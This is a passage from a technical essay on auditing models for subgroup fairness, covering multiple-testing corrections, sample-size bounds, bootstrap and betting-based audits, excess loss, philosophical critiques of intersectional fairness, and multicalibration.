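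The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. If the overall error rate is 10%, an evaluator who tests a single group of 20 people at the 5% level needs five errors to call the group's rate high, while one who tests all 59,048 groups definable from ten yes/no attributes needs 11 errors in a group of that size, a rate of 55%. The correction is stricter than necessary here because many of the groups share most of their members, so their false alarms are not independent.

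### How many people a test needs

Even with a better correction, the required test set grows with the number of groups. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* for yes/no outcomes and groups that do not overlap, such as full combinations of attributes. A group's gap is the absolute difference between its rate and the average rate. With G groups of equal size, distinguishing a model with no gaps from one whose largest gap is at least d takes a number of people proportional to G/d². This is because, if the model treats only one group differently, the evaluator needs roughly 1/d² people from that group to see the gap, and only one person in G belongs to it.

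Ten yes/no attributes, for example, give 1,024 full combinations. Let e be the average of the test's chance of a false alarm and its chance of missing a real gap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with n people,

2e ≥ 1 − √(2[1 − (1 − 2d²/G)ⁿ]).

With 10 attributes, detecting a gap of 20 percentage points with an average error of at most 5% requires a test set of at least about 6,650 people. No test can achieve this with fewer people unless it makes further assumptions, so a test set of 2,000 is much too small. Each extra attribute doubles the requirement, which reaches about 6.8 million people with 20 attributes.

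Their alternative is to test the average gap over the worst-affected share α of the population. This is the tail average again, applied to gaps instead of levels of loss. The test relies on pairs of people from the same group:

- If a group's error rate is r, the model errs on both members of a random pair with probability r².
- The average of r² over all groups, minus the square of the average error rate, is the variance of the error rates between groups.
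- This variance is zero if every group has the same rate. If the average gap in the tail is d, the variance is at least αd².

The evaluator therefore needs enough same-group pairs overall, but not a good estimate for any single group. A random sample of n people contains about n²/(2G) same-group pairs, so they become common once n is well above √G. For the same reason, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays.

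For equal groups, the number of people this test needs is at most proportional to

√G/(αd²) + 1/(α²d⁴).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, with groups of equal size, no test based on a random sample can avoid the dependence on √G. An evaluator can avoid it with designed sampling, which means picking groups at random and testing exactly two people from each, so that everyone tested belongs to a pair. The number of people needed is then proportional to 1/(α²d⁴), however many groups there are. This works only if every group is a very small share of the population and the evaluator can find two people with any combination of traits that comes up.

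The table compares the three requirements for a gap of 20 points and a tail of 20%. It leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the requirements grow but not how many people to recruit.

| Yes/no attributes | Groups | Largest gap | Tail average, random sample | Tail average, designed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 25,600 | 19,600 | 15,600 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 819,200 | 38,300 | 15,600 |
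| 20 | 1,048,576 | 26,200,000 | 143,600 | 15,600 |

With a thousand groups, testing the tail average instead of the largest gap requires only a little less data, but with a million it requires over 99% less. In simulations with 1,024 equally sized groups and a sample of 512 people, a tail-average test on a random sample did about as well as a largest-gap test, and designed sampling did clearly better. When group sizes were very uneven, the tail-average test on a random sample beat the largest-gap test. The simulated disparities were large and widespread, with a fifth of the groups receiving a favourable decision 5% of the time and the rest 50% of the time.

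In exchange for this saving, the evaluator gets only a yes or no answer from the test, which does not identify the groups. Both the test and the confidence interval for the worst-case average loss cover only the tail as a whole, so they can miss a small group with a large gap. If one of 1,024 equal groups has a gap of 50 points and the rest have almost none, the average gap in the worst 20% is only about a quarter of a point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they expect it to be rare in practice.

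Monteiro Paes and colleagues also suggest that 50,000 people would be enough for a tail-average test with 25 yes/no attributes. I would not rely on this figure, because it comes from a lower limit on the test's error and allows an error of 45%, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Their proof leaves open whether a test with that many people would work.

### Bounds for every group at once

An evaluator who wants to name groups needs a margin of error for each one that allows for the search. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate such margins with the bootstrap, which imitates the effect of drawing a new test set by resampling the existing one:

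1. Draw a sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. Repeat this many times, for instance 500.
2. In each sample, compute every group's disparity, meaning its average loss minus a target such as the overall average. Note how far each disparity has moved from its value in the real test set.
3. Divide each movement by a scale that depends on the group's size, and record the largest result in each sample.
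4. Find the value that only 5% of these largest results exceed. Multiply it by each group's scale to get that group's margin.

Because step 3 records the largest movement of any group, the probability that all the bounds hold at once approaches 95% as the test set grows. If two groups share most of their members, their results move together in the resamples, and the margins are narrower than Bonferroni's correction would make them.

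Step 3 needs the scale because estimates for very small groups vary so much by chance that they would otherwise set the margin for every group. Cherian and Candès use a scale that makes the margin proportional to 1/√(group size), as in an ordinary confidence interval, for groups above a chosen share of the data, such as 1%. Below that share, the margin grows much faster as groups get smaller. A group with 0.5% of the data gets a margin four times as wide as a group with 1%, instead of the 1.4 times that 1/√(group size) would give, so the method has little ability to detect disparities in the smallest groups.

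One example tested prediction bands that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, using 1,275 overlapping ranges of a single input between 0 and 5. With 95% confidence, the bands contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every range of length 2.

The bounds are less reliable in small test sets. In a simulation with a 90% target, all the bounds held at once in 84% of trials with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600. They also need a lot of data to be useful. Of the ranges in which the model really met a set error limit, the method could confirm 15% with 100 cases, 43% with 400 and 74% with 1,600, even though there was only one attribute.

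The guarantee requires a family of groups with a limited VC dimension, such as ranges of age or combinations of recorded traits. A search over every group above a minimum size does not meet this condition when the attributes are continuous, so the evaluator has to use new data to test any group the search finds.

### Certifying groups and flagging them

Cherian and Candès use one error guarantee for certifying that a model serves a group adequately and another for flagging a group as badly served. A false certificate can leave people unprotected, so they require a high probability that all the certificates are correct. For flags, they control the false discovery rate, the average proportion of flags that are wrong, because a false flag mostly wastes the time spent investigating it.

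They do this with a standard method called Benjamini–Hochberg. The evaluator computes a p-value for each group, which is the chance of a disparity at least as large as the one observed if the true disparity were no more than the tolerance. Suppose there are 100 groups and the evaluator accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002, and so on. If the seventh is the last one below its limit, the evaluator flags the first seven groups. Bonferroni's correction would compare all 100 p-values with 0.001.

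Cherian and Candès applied this to the COMPAS scores of 6,781 defendants, examining combinations of race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate, here the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labelled high-risk, was at least 5 points above average. Earlier work had found higher rates for Black defendants. Cherian and Candès traced this to younger Black defendants, and also flagged nearly every other group under 25. When they looked at how often a high-risk label proved correct, they instead flagged women, women under 25, and white women under 25.

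Resampling can be slow when there are many groups. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, avoid it by calculating how far the weights on the test cases must move from equal for a proposed set of disparities to hold exactly. The more the weights have to change, the stronger the evidence against the proposed disparities. In large samples, the amount of change follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each group, so the evaluator can look up the threshold for rejecting them. Tang and colleagues report that their confidence intervals come closer to the intended coverage than bootstrap intervals and are several orders of magnitude faster to compute.

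The method needs a finite list of groups, none of them vanishingly small. When testing the hypothesis that no group has a disparity, the list also cannot include a group together with all its parts, because the extra group adds no information and makes the calculation fail. An evaluator who lists Black women and Black men would have to leave out "Black people".

The bigger problem is that Tang and colleagues issue a certificate of fairness whenever the test fails to find a significant disparity. With only a handful of people in each group, almost any model would pass. Cherian and Candès use a better rule and certify a group only when the whole margin of error lies within the tolerance, so a small test set leads to fewer certificates instead of more.

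### Decoys and a second sample

Another way to allow for a search is to see what the same search finds when there is nothing to find. *Measurement Under Selection* does this with a procedure called JANUS, which checks whether listed properties of test cases go with higher or lower error rates. The properties in its experiments describe questions put to a language model, but they could equally describe people. The procedure is as follows:

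1. Write down the list of yes/no properties, and split the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. In the discovery set, compute the difference in error rate between cases with and without each property.
3. Create decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the cases, leaving the errors where they are. Any difference for a decoy is due to chance.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the decoys suggest that no more than 10% of the selected properties are false.
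5. Recompute the differences for the selected properties in the holdout set. Report a property only if the difference is at least 10 points and in the same direction as before.

Suppose there are 40 real properties and 200 decoys, and at some threshold eight real properties and ten decoys pass. Since 5% of the decoys pass, we would expect about two of the 40 real properties to pass by chance. That is a quarter of the eight that passed, so the threshold has to go up.

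In a controlled test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables and answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five involved questions that required a long chain of lookups, which the experimenters had designed to be difficult. The error rate was 65% on these questions and 7.5% on the rest. The sixth pattern was a lower error rate when the relevant rows were near the ends of the tables.

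On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue (150 questions) and LongBench v2 (115), JANUS confirmed no groups. SliceLine, run on the same answers, returned groups with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%, and 85–93% on LongBench v2, where it was 51%. An evaluator might well have reported these groups as findings.

The disparities in these groups may still be real, because JANUS had little chance of confirming a moderate disparity. In simulations with samples of the same sizes, it confirmed a planted difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. To confirm a difference 80% of the time, it needed a true difference of about 36 to 37 points for the controlled test and MuSiQue, and 46 to 47 points for LongBench v2. Detection may be harder in practice, because each property in the simulations applied to about half of the cases, while a badly served group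 may make up only 5% of them.

The decoys seem to add little. Exact permutation tests, which work out every possible shuffle of a property's labels, gave the same six patterns and the same empty results as JANUS when combined with Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%. JANUS was also more likely to report a pattern when none existed. For LongBench v2, the chance was 8.5%, against 1.4% for the standard method with the same holdout check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the chance for JANUS to 3.7%. The holdout set helped more. For LongBench v2, it cut the chance of a false finding from 23.0% to 8.5% with JANUS, and from 4.6% to 1.4% with the standard method.

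### Auditing one case at a time

All these methods assume that the evaluator has a test set with known answers. When an expert has to judge each answer, as with a system that summarises medical notes, the evaluator may prefer to check a few cases, follow up on whatever looks suspicious, and stop when the result seems clear. Ordinary p-values are not valid under this procedure. An evaluator who recomputes the p-value after each case and stops once it falls below 5% will eventually find a "significant" failure even in a model that meets the standard.

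Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by treating an audit as a series of bets. The auditor bets against the claim that the model's error rate is within a set limit in every group above a minimum size. At each step, the auditor chooses a group, draws a random case from it and checks the model's answer. The auditor's stake grows if the answer is wrong and shrinks if it is right.

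Suppose the limit is an error rate of 20%, and the auditor bets that the true rate in the chosen group is 40%. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.20 = 2, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If the true rate is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is

0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 1,

so the auditor cannot expect to gain. If the true rate is lower, the auditor loses on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then implies that a stake of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 while the claim is true. The auditor can therefore reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, and can switch groups or stop at any time. There is no separate correction for the number of groups tried, because bets on the wrong groups lose money.

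A conclusion from 20 cases therefore requires at least nine errors, an observed error rate of 45%, which is more than twice the limit. Nine errors and 11 correct answers give a stake of 2⁹ × 0.75¹¹ = 21.6, just enough. If the true rate were 25%, the stake would tend to shrink even though the group would be over the limit. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem with versions of the test that adjust the bet as results come in and allow for a period in which the auditor is still looking for the right group.

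In simulations based on science exam questions, an auditor who knew which group was failing could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 cases. A program that had to learn where the failures occurred needed more cases. Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the type of fact. When the required accuracy was 83%, the learning program concentrated on the types with low accuracy, although it was not given each case's type.

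An auditor can also pass the model, but only after testing a number of cases fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass a model earlier. A pass means that this auditor's strategy did not settle on a failing group. For a pass to show that the model meets the limit for every group, the strategy must be certain to find a failing group eventually if one exists, and even then the guarantee holds only as the number of cases grows indefinitely. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models that did have a failing group.

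### A procedure for reporting

An evaluator with a fixed test set can combine the most useful parts of these methods:

1. Before looking at any errors, write down the core attributes, the measure of loss, the minimum group size and the smallest disparity that would matter.
2. Split the test set at random into a search half and a confirmation half.
3. Search the first half with any method. Turn each group found into a fixed rule that anyone could apply to a new person, and take only a few groups forward.
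4. Apply the rules to the confirmation half. Correct for the number of groups taken forward, using Benjamini–Hochberg to flag groups or simultaneous bounds to certify them. Report the disparities from this half, since those from the search half are probably exaggerated.
5. State how large a disparity the confirmation half could have missed.

The drawback of splitting the data is that the confirmation half has only half as many people from each group. If the evaluator only cares about a fixed family of simple groups, the bounds of Cherian and Candès let them use the whole test set for both searching and testing. For an open search, splitting seems safer.

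The last step matters most when the evaluator confirms no disparity. Suppose the test set has 2,000 people, the overall error rate is 10%, and the evaluator tests five groups in the confirmation half, each at the 1% level. A group with 5% of the population has about 50 people in that half. Its true error rate would have to be about 26% for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of confirming that it is above average. A group with 1% of the population has about ten people, and its true error rate would have to be about 58%. The evaluator should publish these two error rates with the result, because the model could still be wrong about half the time for a group with 1% of the population.

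## Deciding whether the worst-scoring group is disadvantaged

Suppose a search finds a group with an error rate of 30%, and new data confirm that rate. The evaluator knows that the model is often wrong about these people, but not whether anyone has treated them unjustly. Their outcomes may be hard for any model to predict, the recorded outcomes may be wrong, the training data may contain too few people like them, or the model may rely on the wrong features. These causes call for different remedies, and some involve an injustice while others may not.

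### Explanations for a high loss

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded variables. Bias here means the error that comes from using a type of model that cannot represent the pattern in the group, however much data it has. Variance is the error that comes from learning on one limited sample. (For yes/no errors the formula weights some of these terms, because random variation occasionally corrects a mistake.)

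Noise arises because people with the same records can have different outcomes. If 28% of patients with a certain record return to hospital within a month, the best yes/no prediction is "no" for all of them, and it is wrong 28% of the time. An evaluator can estimate noise by checking how often people with nearly identical records had different outcomes. Chen and colleagues did this with census records of 32,561 people, for a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so noise probably explains much of the men's higher error rate.

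Such estimates rest on assumptions about the data, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that the best possible classifier is usually unavailable for comparison. A more practical check is to train several strong models of different kinds. If one does clearly better on the group, some of the original errors were avoidable. If none does, the result is less conclusive, because the models may all lack the same information.

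The census example also shows that overall error can identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. The men's error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher (give or take 6.9), so a search on overall error would have returned men. But among people who earned more than $50,000, the model missed 44.8% of women and 38.8% of men. This difference is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but missing a high earner could lead to an unfairly low salary if employers relied on the predictions. In executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and only 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

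To see whether a group does badly because the training data contain too few similar people, the evaluator can retrain the model on increasing amounts of data and fit a curve to the group's error:

error(n) ≈ a·n^(−b) + δ,

where n is the number of training cases and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In the census example, the gap between women and men in missed high earners shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would reduce it to about 4 points. The gap in false positives, which were more common among men, would settle at about 8 points, so more data of the same kind would not remove it.

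A group's size alone is a poor guide to how well a model performs on it. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, the model did best on Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the total, while white patients made up 70.8%.

When a model relies on the wrong features, like the one that looked for chest drains, the same score often means a different risk in different groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that this does not happen with a model that makes the best use of all the recorded information, including group membership. Among people to whom such a model gives a 20% risk, 20% have the outcome in every group. If a model gives some people in the worst-scoring group a 20% risk and 35% of them have the outcome, a better model is possible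 with the existing records. Matching percentages are weaker evidence that the model cannot be improved, since a model that gives everybody their group's average risk also produces them, although it cannot tell one member of a group from another.

Ferrara describes a test based instead on how much each feature contributed to each of the model's decisions. The test trains a second model to predict each person's group from these contributions. This can expose a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the groups' final rates match. However, the second model may also succeed because the groups differ in a relevant feature such as education, so a positive result needs further investigation.

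Wrong labels are the hardest problem to detect, and Chen and colleagues leave them out of their analysis. They can make a good model look bad. Suppose a model is right about 95% of a group, but 20% of the group's recorded outcomes are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The measured error rate is

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23,

or 23%, when the true rate is 5%.

Wrong labels can also hide a badly served group completely. The commercial health score that understated Black patients' needs was a prediction of costs. If it had predicted costs perfectly, its loss would have been zero, and a search over that loss would never have found those patients. Pfohl and colleagues warn that nobody can detect this kind of error from the same data without knowing how the bias arose. The evaluator needs an independent measurement, such as other experts' labels for a random sample of the group's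 cases, or a different record of the same need to compare with the predictions.

### Loss compared with the best achievable

Even with correct labels and plenty of data, a model should not be expected to perform equally well for every group. Pfohl and colleagues argue that models which do as well as possible for every group usually do better for some than for others, because the groups differ in their features, their outcomes or the relationship between the two.

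*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, an earlier study that Pfohl also led, gives an example. Among 212,140 patients in Stanford's hospital records, 0.69% of those aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.08% of those aged 75 to 89. Average cross-entropy loss rose with the death rate across almost all the groups. But the model ranked patients by risk equally well in the youngest and oldest groups, with an AUC of 0.73 in both. A model that assigned every patient the death rate of their age group would have a loss of about 0.04 for the youngest patients and 0.17 for the oldest. A search on raw loss would therefore tend to return the oldest patients because they die more often, even if the model served them no worse.

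The study's adjustment subtracts the loss of this baseline model. That removes the effect of the death rate, but it compares each group's loss with that of a very weak model rather than the best possible one. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type could achieve for that group. In every group, an excess loss of zero means that no model of this type could do better for that group.

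The two measures can disagree about who is worst served. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within a month.

| | Rural patients over 75 | Women under 40 with kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 30% | 18% |
| Best achievable with current records | 28% | 8% |
| Excess | 2 points | 10 points |
| Best achievable if rural clinics ran the same tests as city hospitals | 12% | 8% |
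| Excess over that standard | 18 points | 10 points |

The rural patients appear worse served when the groups are ranked by raw loss, but a better model could improve their results by only 2 points. Ranking by excess loss puts the younger women first as the worse-served group, because more than half of the model's errors on them could be avoided with the existing records.

The last two rows reverse the order again. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* proves that recording extra tests for the same people can never raise their best achievable loss, provided the model can ignore those tests. The rural patients may therefore be hard to predict only because their clinics run fewer tests. Excess loss leaves out this difficulty because it subtracts the best loss achievable with the tests that were recorded. Someone deciding whether these patients are disadvantaged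 should also ask why the information is missing, since the remedy may be to run another blood test rather than build a new model.

The evaluator can search on excess loss, at least approximately, by training a strong second model on separate data. The evaluator then subtracts the second model's loss from the original model's loss for each person and runs the same search on the differences. The second model's loss cannot be lower than the best achievable loss on average, so any gap that new data confirm is a lower bound on the group's true excess loss. Chen and colleagues note that noise cancels out when two models are compared on the same cases.

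Another approach is to compare groups after matching them on relevant differences. Suppose a model errs on 5% of simple cases and 25% of complicated ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. If complicated cases make up 20% of one group's cases and 60% of another's, the groups' error rates are 9% and 17%. Reweighting the second group's cases to match the first group's mix lowers its error rate to 9%.

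According to Pfohl and colleagues, the right way to match depends on what causes what. If the same features lead to the same outcomes in every group, the evaluator should compare people with similar features. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone, the evaluator should compare patients with the same true diagnosis, as long as the model does not use group membership. In other situations, even the best model can fail both comparisons, and the evaluator has to check instead whether scores mean the same thing in each group. If a gap disappears after matching, the evaluator should still ask why one group has so many complicated cases, since the reason may be poverty or poor earlier care.

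### Rawls's worst-off group

Li and colleagues defend focusing on the worst-served group by treating loss as a resource that a model distributes and applying Rawls's difference principle to it. The principle fits their measure in some ways. Both are based on the level the worst-off reach instead of the gap between groups, so making everyone else worse off does not count as an improvement under either. Two models can also be compared when their worst-served groups differ, because the difference principle likewise compares whoever is worst off under each arrangement.

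The people in a statistical tail may not be a group in Rawls's sense. They may share nothing except a high expected loss, whereas Rawls often thinks of groups as social positions, such as unskilled worker. But in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he also allows a purely statistical definition, under which the least advantaged are everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. The lack of a shared identity is therefore not a decisive objection to treating them as a group.

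A bigger problem is that the tail contains the people with the highest loss from one model, and high loss is weak evidence of disadvantage in Rawls's sense. Rawls ranks people by their prospects over a whole life, including their opportunities, income and wealth, and he applies the principle to a society's main institutions. The people with the highest loss in a credit model might be wealthy investors with irregular incomes, who can easily borrow elsewhere. A mistake can also benefit the person concerned, yet a simple yes/no loss counts a wrongly granted loan the same as a wrongly refused one.

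An evaluator could get closer to Rawls by counting only harmful mistakes and searching among people with poor prospects, such as those on low incomes. Without changes like these, Li and colleagues use the form of the difference principle without its account of who is worst off. Predefined groups do not necessarily fit that account either, since every race and both sexes include rich and poor people.

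### Too little data for each group

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, attribute the difficulty to a lack of data. In their example, a fairly modest European audit might have to cover three yes/no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. These give 2,592 combinations, many of which would contain hardly anyone in a normal test set.

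Their moral objection is to methods that deal with this by lowering the standard for small groups. They call for "minimal justice", which requires that the standard not be lower for groups that already face injustice. The size-weighted score of Kearns and colleagues may break this rule, because it leaves the smallest groups with no protection. The weighting also gives developers a reason not to collect more data on a badly served group, because doing so makes the model look less fair. If a model is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall, the weighted gap is 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data, but 0.14 when it makes up 20%.

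The same complaint applies to the minimum group size in an open search and to New York's 2% exception for fixed lists. Some limit is unavoidable, but an evaluator can base it on how many people a reliable estimate requires, and can collect extra data on small groups known to face discrimination.

Himmelreich and colleagues also propose replacing equality with sufficiency, so that a model passes if it is accurate enough for everyone. For a group of n people with measured accuracy m, they calculate the range

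m ± 1.64 √(m(1 − m)/n).

Under their "optimist" rule, the model passes unless some group's whole range is below the required accuracy, while the "pessimist" rule requires every group's whole range to be above it. Suppose the required accuracy is 75%, and the model is right about 16 people in a group of 20. The group's range is about 65% to 95%, which includes 75%, so the model passes under the optimist rule and fails under the pessimist rule.

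The pessimist's rule suits a hospital better, but this formula is unsafe for very small groups. If the model is right about all three members of a group, m is 1 and the range has no width, so the group meets any requirement. An exact calculation would put the lower limit at about 37%. With that correction, sufficiency seems a better basis than equality for judging a worst-scoring group. It also fits the robustness certificate, which already tests whether groups of a given size meet a fixed limit, though only on average.

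### Kong's objection

Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, makes a more fundamental criticism. She disputes the view that a model is intersectionally fair when some rate, such as the approval rate for loans, is roughly equal across all combinations of protected attributes. Comparing such rates differs from searching for groups with high loss, but most of her argument is relevant to both.

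Kong argues that intersectionality is about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together, and that combining attributes in a table leaves this out. She traces errors like those that face-analysis systems make on darker-skinned women to underpaid workers who collect images under a company's instructions, to technology firms that employ few Black women, and to a habit of treating white men as the standard human being. Adding "Black women" to an audit does not change these causes.

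Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, describe intersectionality as the study of "interlocking systems of power and oppression", but Kong objects that the measure they propose compares only outcomes. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of the field, takes up her observation that fairness papers often reduce intersectionality to fairness between subgroups.

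Kong also presents a dilemma about which groups count. A hiring model might prefer Asian men with work visas and degrees from the US East Coast to Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. The second group may need protection, or the difference may be a coincidence. An evaluator who keeps splitting groups to cover every such case ends up with individuals, but stopping earlier is arbitrary and repeats the original mistake of checking only race or only gender. Kong also objects to stopping when groups become too small for statistics, because oppression may be the reason a group is small in the data.

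The dilemma is a bigger problem for a fixed list than for an open search. An open search can measure how badly the model serves the second group of Asian men without anyone first deciding whether they deserve protection. But it still needs a minimum group size, and it can use only recorded attributes. Kong cites a non-binary traveller whose body an airport scanner marks as suspicious whether the operator presses "male" or "female". If the system has no other category, neither kind of audit can identify non-binary people as a group. Nor can a search determine whether a disparity is a coincidence or an injustice, because that depends on the history behind it.

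Kong's last argument is that equal rates can be unfair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy programme. Admitting a third of each group brings in ten white men and one Black woman, which preserves the imbalance in a field that has long discouraged Black women. Kong thinks fairness may require admitting two or all three of the women. This is an objection to statistical parity, which a search for high error rates does not depend on. But low error rates do not guarantee fairness either. A model that predicts reoffending equally well for everyone could still be used to lengthen prison sentences, when the same predictions could be used to direct people to help with housing or addiction. Pfohl and colleagues agree that fairness depends on the effects of the decisions people make with a model, and is not a property of the model itself.

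Kong anticipates the objection that changing society is not a software tester's job. She accepts that computer scientists are not solely responsible for ending oppression, but asks them to work with the communities their models affect. She also regards equalising results across intersectional groups as a step forward. Her argument therefore counts strongly against calling a model fair because it passed an audit, but much less against running the audit. Gender Shades measured only error rates, but the companies it named then reduced their errors on darker-skinned women.

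There is also evidence that the usual measures of intersectional fairness miss part of what they are meant to detect. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, created artificial loan data in which they could include separate effects of race and gender, an effect of the combination alone, or both. Several measures, including those of Kearns and colleagues and of Foulds and colleagues, responded far more strongly to the separate effects than to the effect of the combination. A search on total loss does not distinguish these effects either, so an evaluator looking for the excess that Crenshaw described has to calculate it separately.

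### When the worst group hides a smaller wrong

An open search can also draw attention to the wrong people. Suppose a lender's model refuses 24% of creditworthy applicants in the worst-served 5%, who are mostly people with irregular incomes, of every race and both sexes. It also refuses 12% of creditworthy Black women, compared with 8% of other creditworthy applicants. The search returns only the first group. Yet irregular incomes may be hard to assess, while the higher refusal rate for Black women may be unlawful and may continue a long history of refusing loans to Black applicants.

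A similar problem arises when developers train a model to minimize its worst-case loss. In simulations, *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) found that groups with very noisy outcomes dominated the training, so the model could neglect the other groups. Using excess loss reduces this risk. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) also argues for excess loss for this reason, but notes that it does not address other sources of unfairness, such as a biased dataset. In the lending example, searching on excess loss might remove people with irregular incomes from the top of the list, but another mixed group could still rank above Black women.

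Checking a fixed list of groups can establish whether a model treats a group singled out by law or history worse than others, even by a small amount. An open search estimates how badly the model might serve any group above a certain size. The lender could refuse 24% of the worst-served 5% of applicants whether its refusal rates differ between Black women and everyone else or are equal for every race and sex.

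The evaluator should therefore test the legally protected groups separately, with their own threshold, whatever the open search finds. The open search can then add detail. If Black women make up 6% of creditworthy applicants but 15% of the worst-served 5%, one in eight of them is among the worst served, compared with one in twenty creditworthy applicants overall. A further search among Black women alone could show whether the lender's mistakes fall mainly on, say, those who are older or self-employed.

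## Improving the model for the groups found

Once an evaluator has confirmed that a model serves a group badly, the developer can collect more data on the group, correct the model's outputs, or retrain the model with a different objective. Collecting data is the least intrusive remedy because the developer can keep the same learning method and nobody's predictions have to get worse. Correcting outputs changes some people's predictions but leaves the underlying model unchanged. Retraining with a different objective can change everyone's predictions, and often increases errors for some people to reduce them for others.

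### Collecting more data

To collect data on a group, the developer needs a rule for recognising its members, but does not need to know who belongs to it once the model is in use. The developer can use the rule to recruit members directly instead of finding them by random sampling. This works even when the group is an unnamed worst-served 5%, because the loss predictor flags people from their core attributes alone.

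How much a group benefits from more data depends on why the model does badly on it. In an earlier example, a model erred on 18% of women under 40 with kidney disease, and the best achievable rate was 8%. If the avoidable part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, collecting data on four times as many of these women would halve it from 10 points to 5, lowering the error rate to 13%. Quadrupling the data on rural patients over 75, whose error rate of 30% was only 2 points above the best achievable, would lower their rate by 1 point. In the hospital alert study, adding patients with anaemia and lung disease helped, although part of the gain may have come from adding data from new hospitals.

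### Correcting the outputs: multicalibration

Some groups do badly because the model consistently overestimates or underestimates their risk, which a developer can correct without retraining. A model is calibrated if about 20% of the people to whom it gives a 20% risk have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, require this to hold within every group in a large family, even when the groups overlap. The correction is a loop:

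1. Find a group and a range of scores in which the average prediction differs from the actual rate by more than a set tolerance. This is a learning problem, much like the audits of Kearns and colleagues.
2. Add the difference to the prediction of everyone in that group and range.
3. Search again using the corrected predictions, and stop when no group and range exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose a hospital model predicts a 20% risk of returning within a month for every patient, and the family of groups is women, men, older people and younger people. Each row of the table represents a quarter of the patients.

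| | Actual rate | Original score | After correction 1 | After correction 2 | After correction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Older men | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Younger women | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Older women | 40% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

Overall, 30% of women actually return, so the first correction raises women's scores by 10 points, to 30%. The older people now scored at 30% are all women, and 40% of them return, so the second correction raises their scores to 40%. The women still at 30% are the younger ones, and the third correction lowers their scores back to 20%.

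The third correction partly undoes the first, which raises the question of why the loop ever ends. Let y be the outcome (1 or 0), f the prediction, and d the average of y − f among the people the loop is about to correct. Adding d to their predictions changes their mean squared error to

E[(y − f − d)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2d·E[y − f] + d² = E[(y − f)²] − d².

If these people make up a share s of the population, the overall squared error falls by s·d². In the example it falls by 0.005, then by 0.0025 twice. Squared error cannot go below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. If the loop ignores gaps under 5 points and sets of people under 1% of the population, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.000025, and a model that starts with a squared error of 0.15 needs at most 6,000 corrections. On a finite dataset some of these corrections would fit chance patterns, so the developer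 has to check the result on other data.

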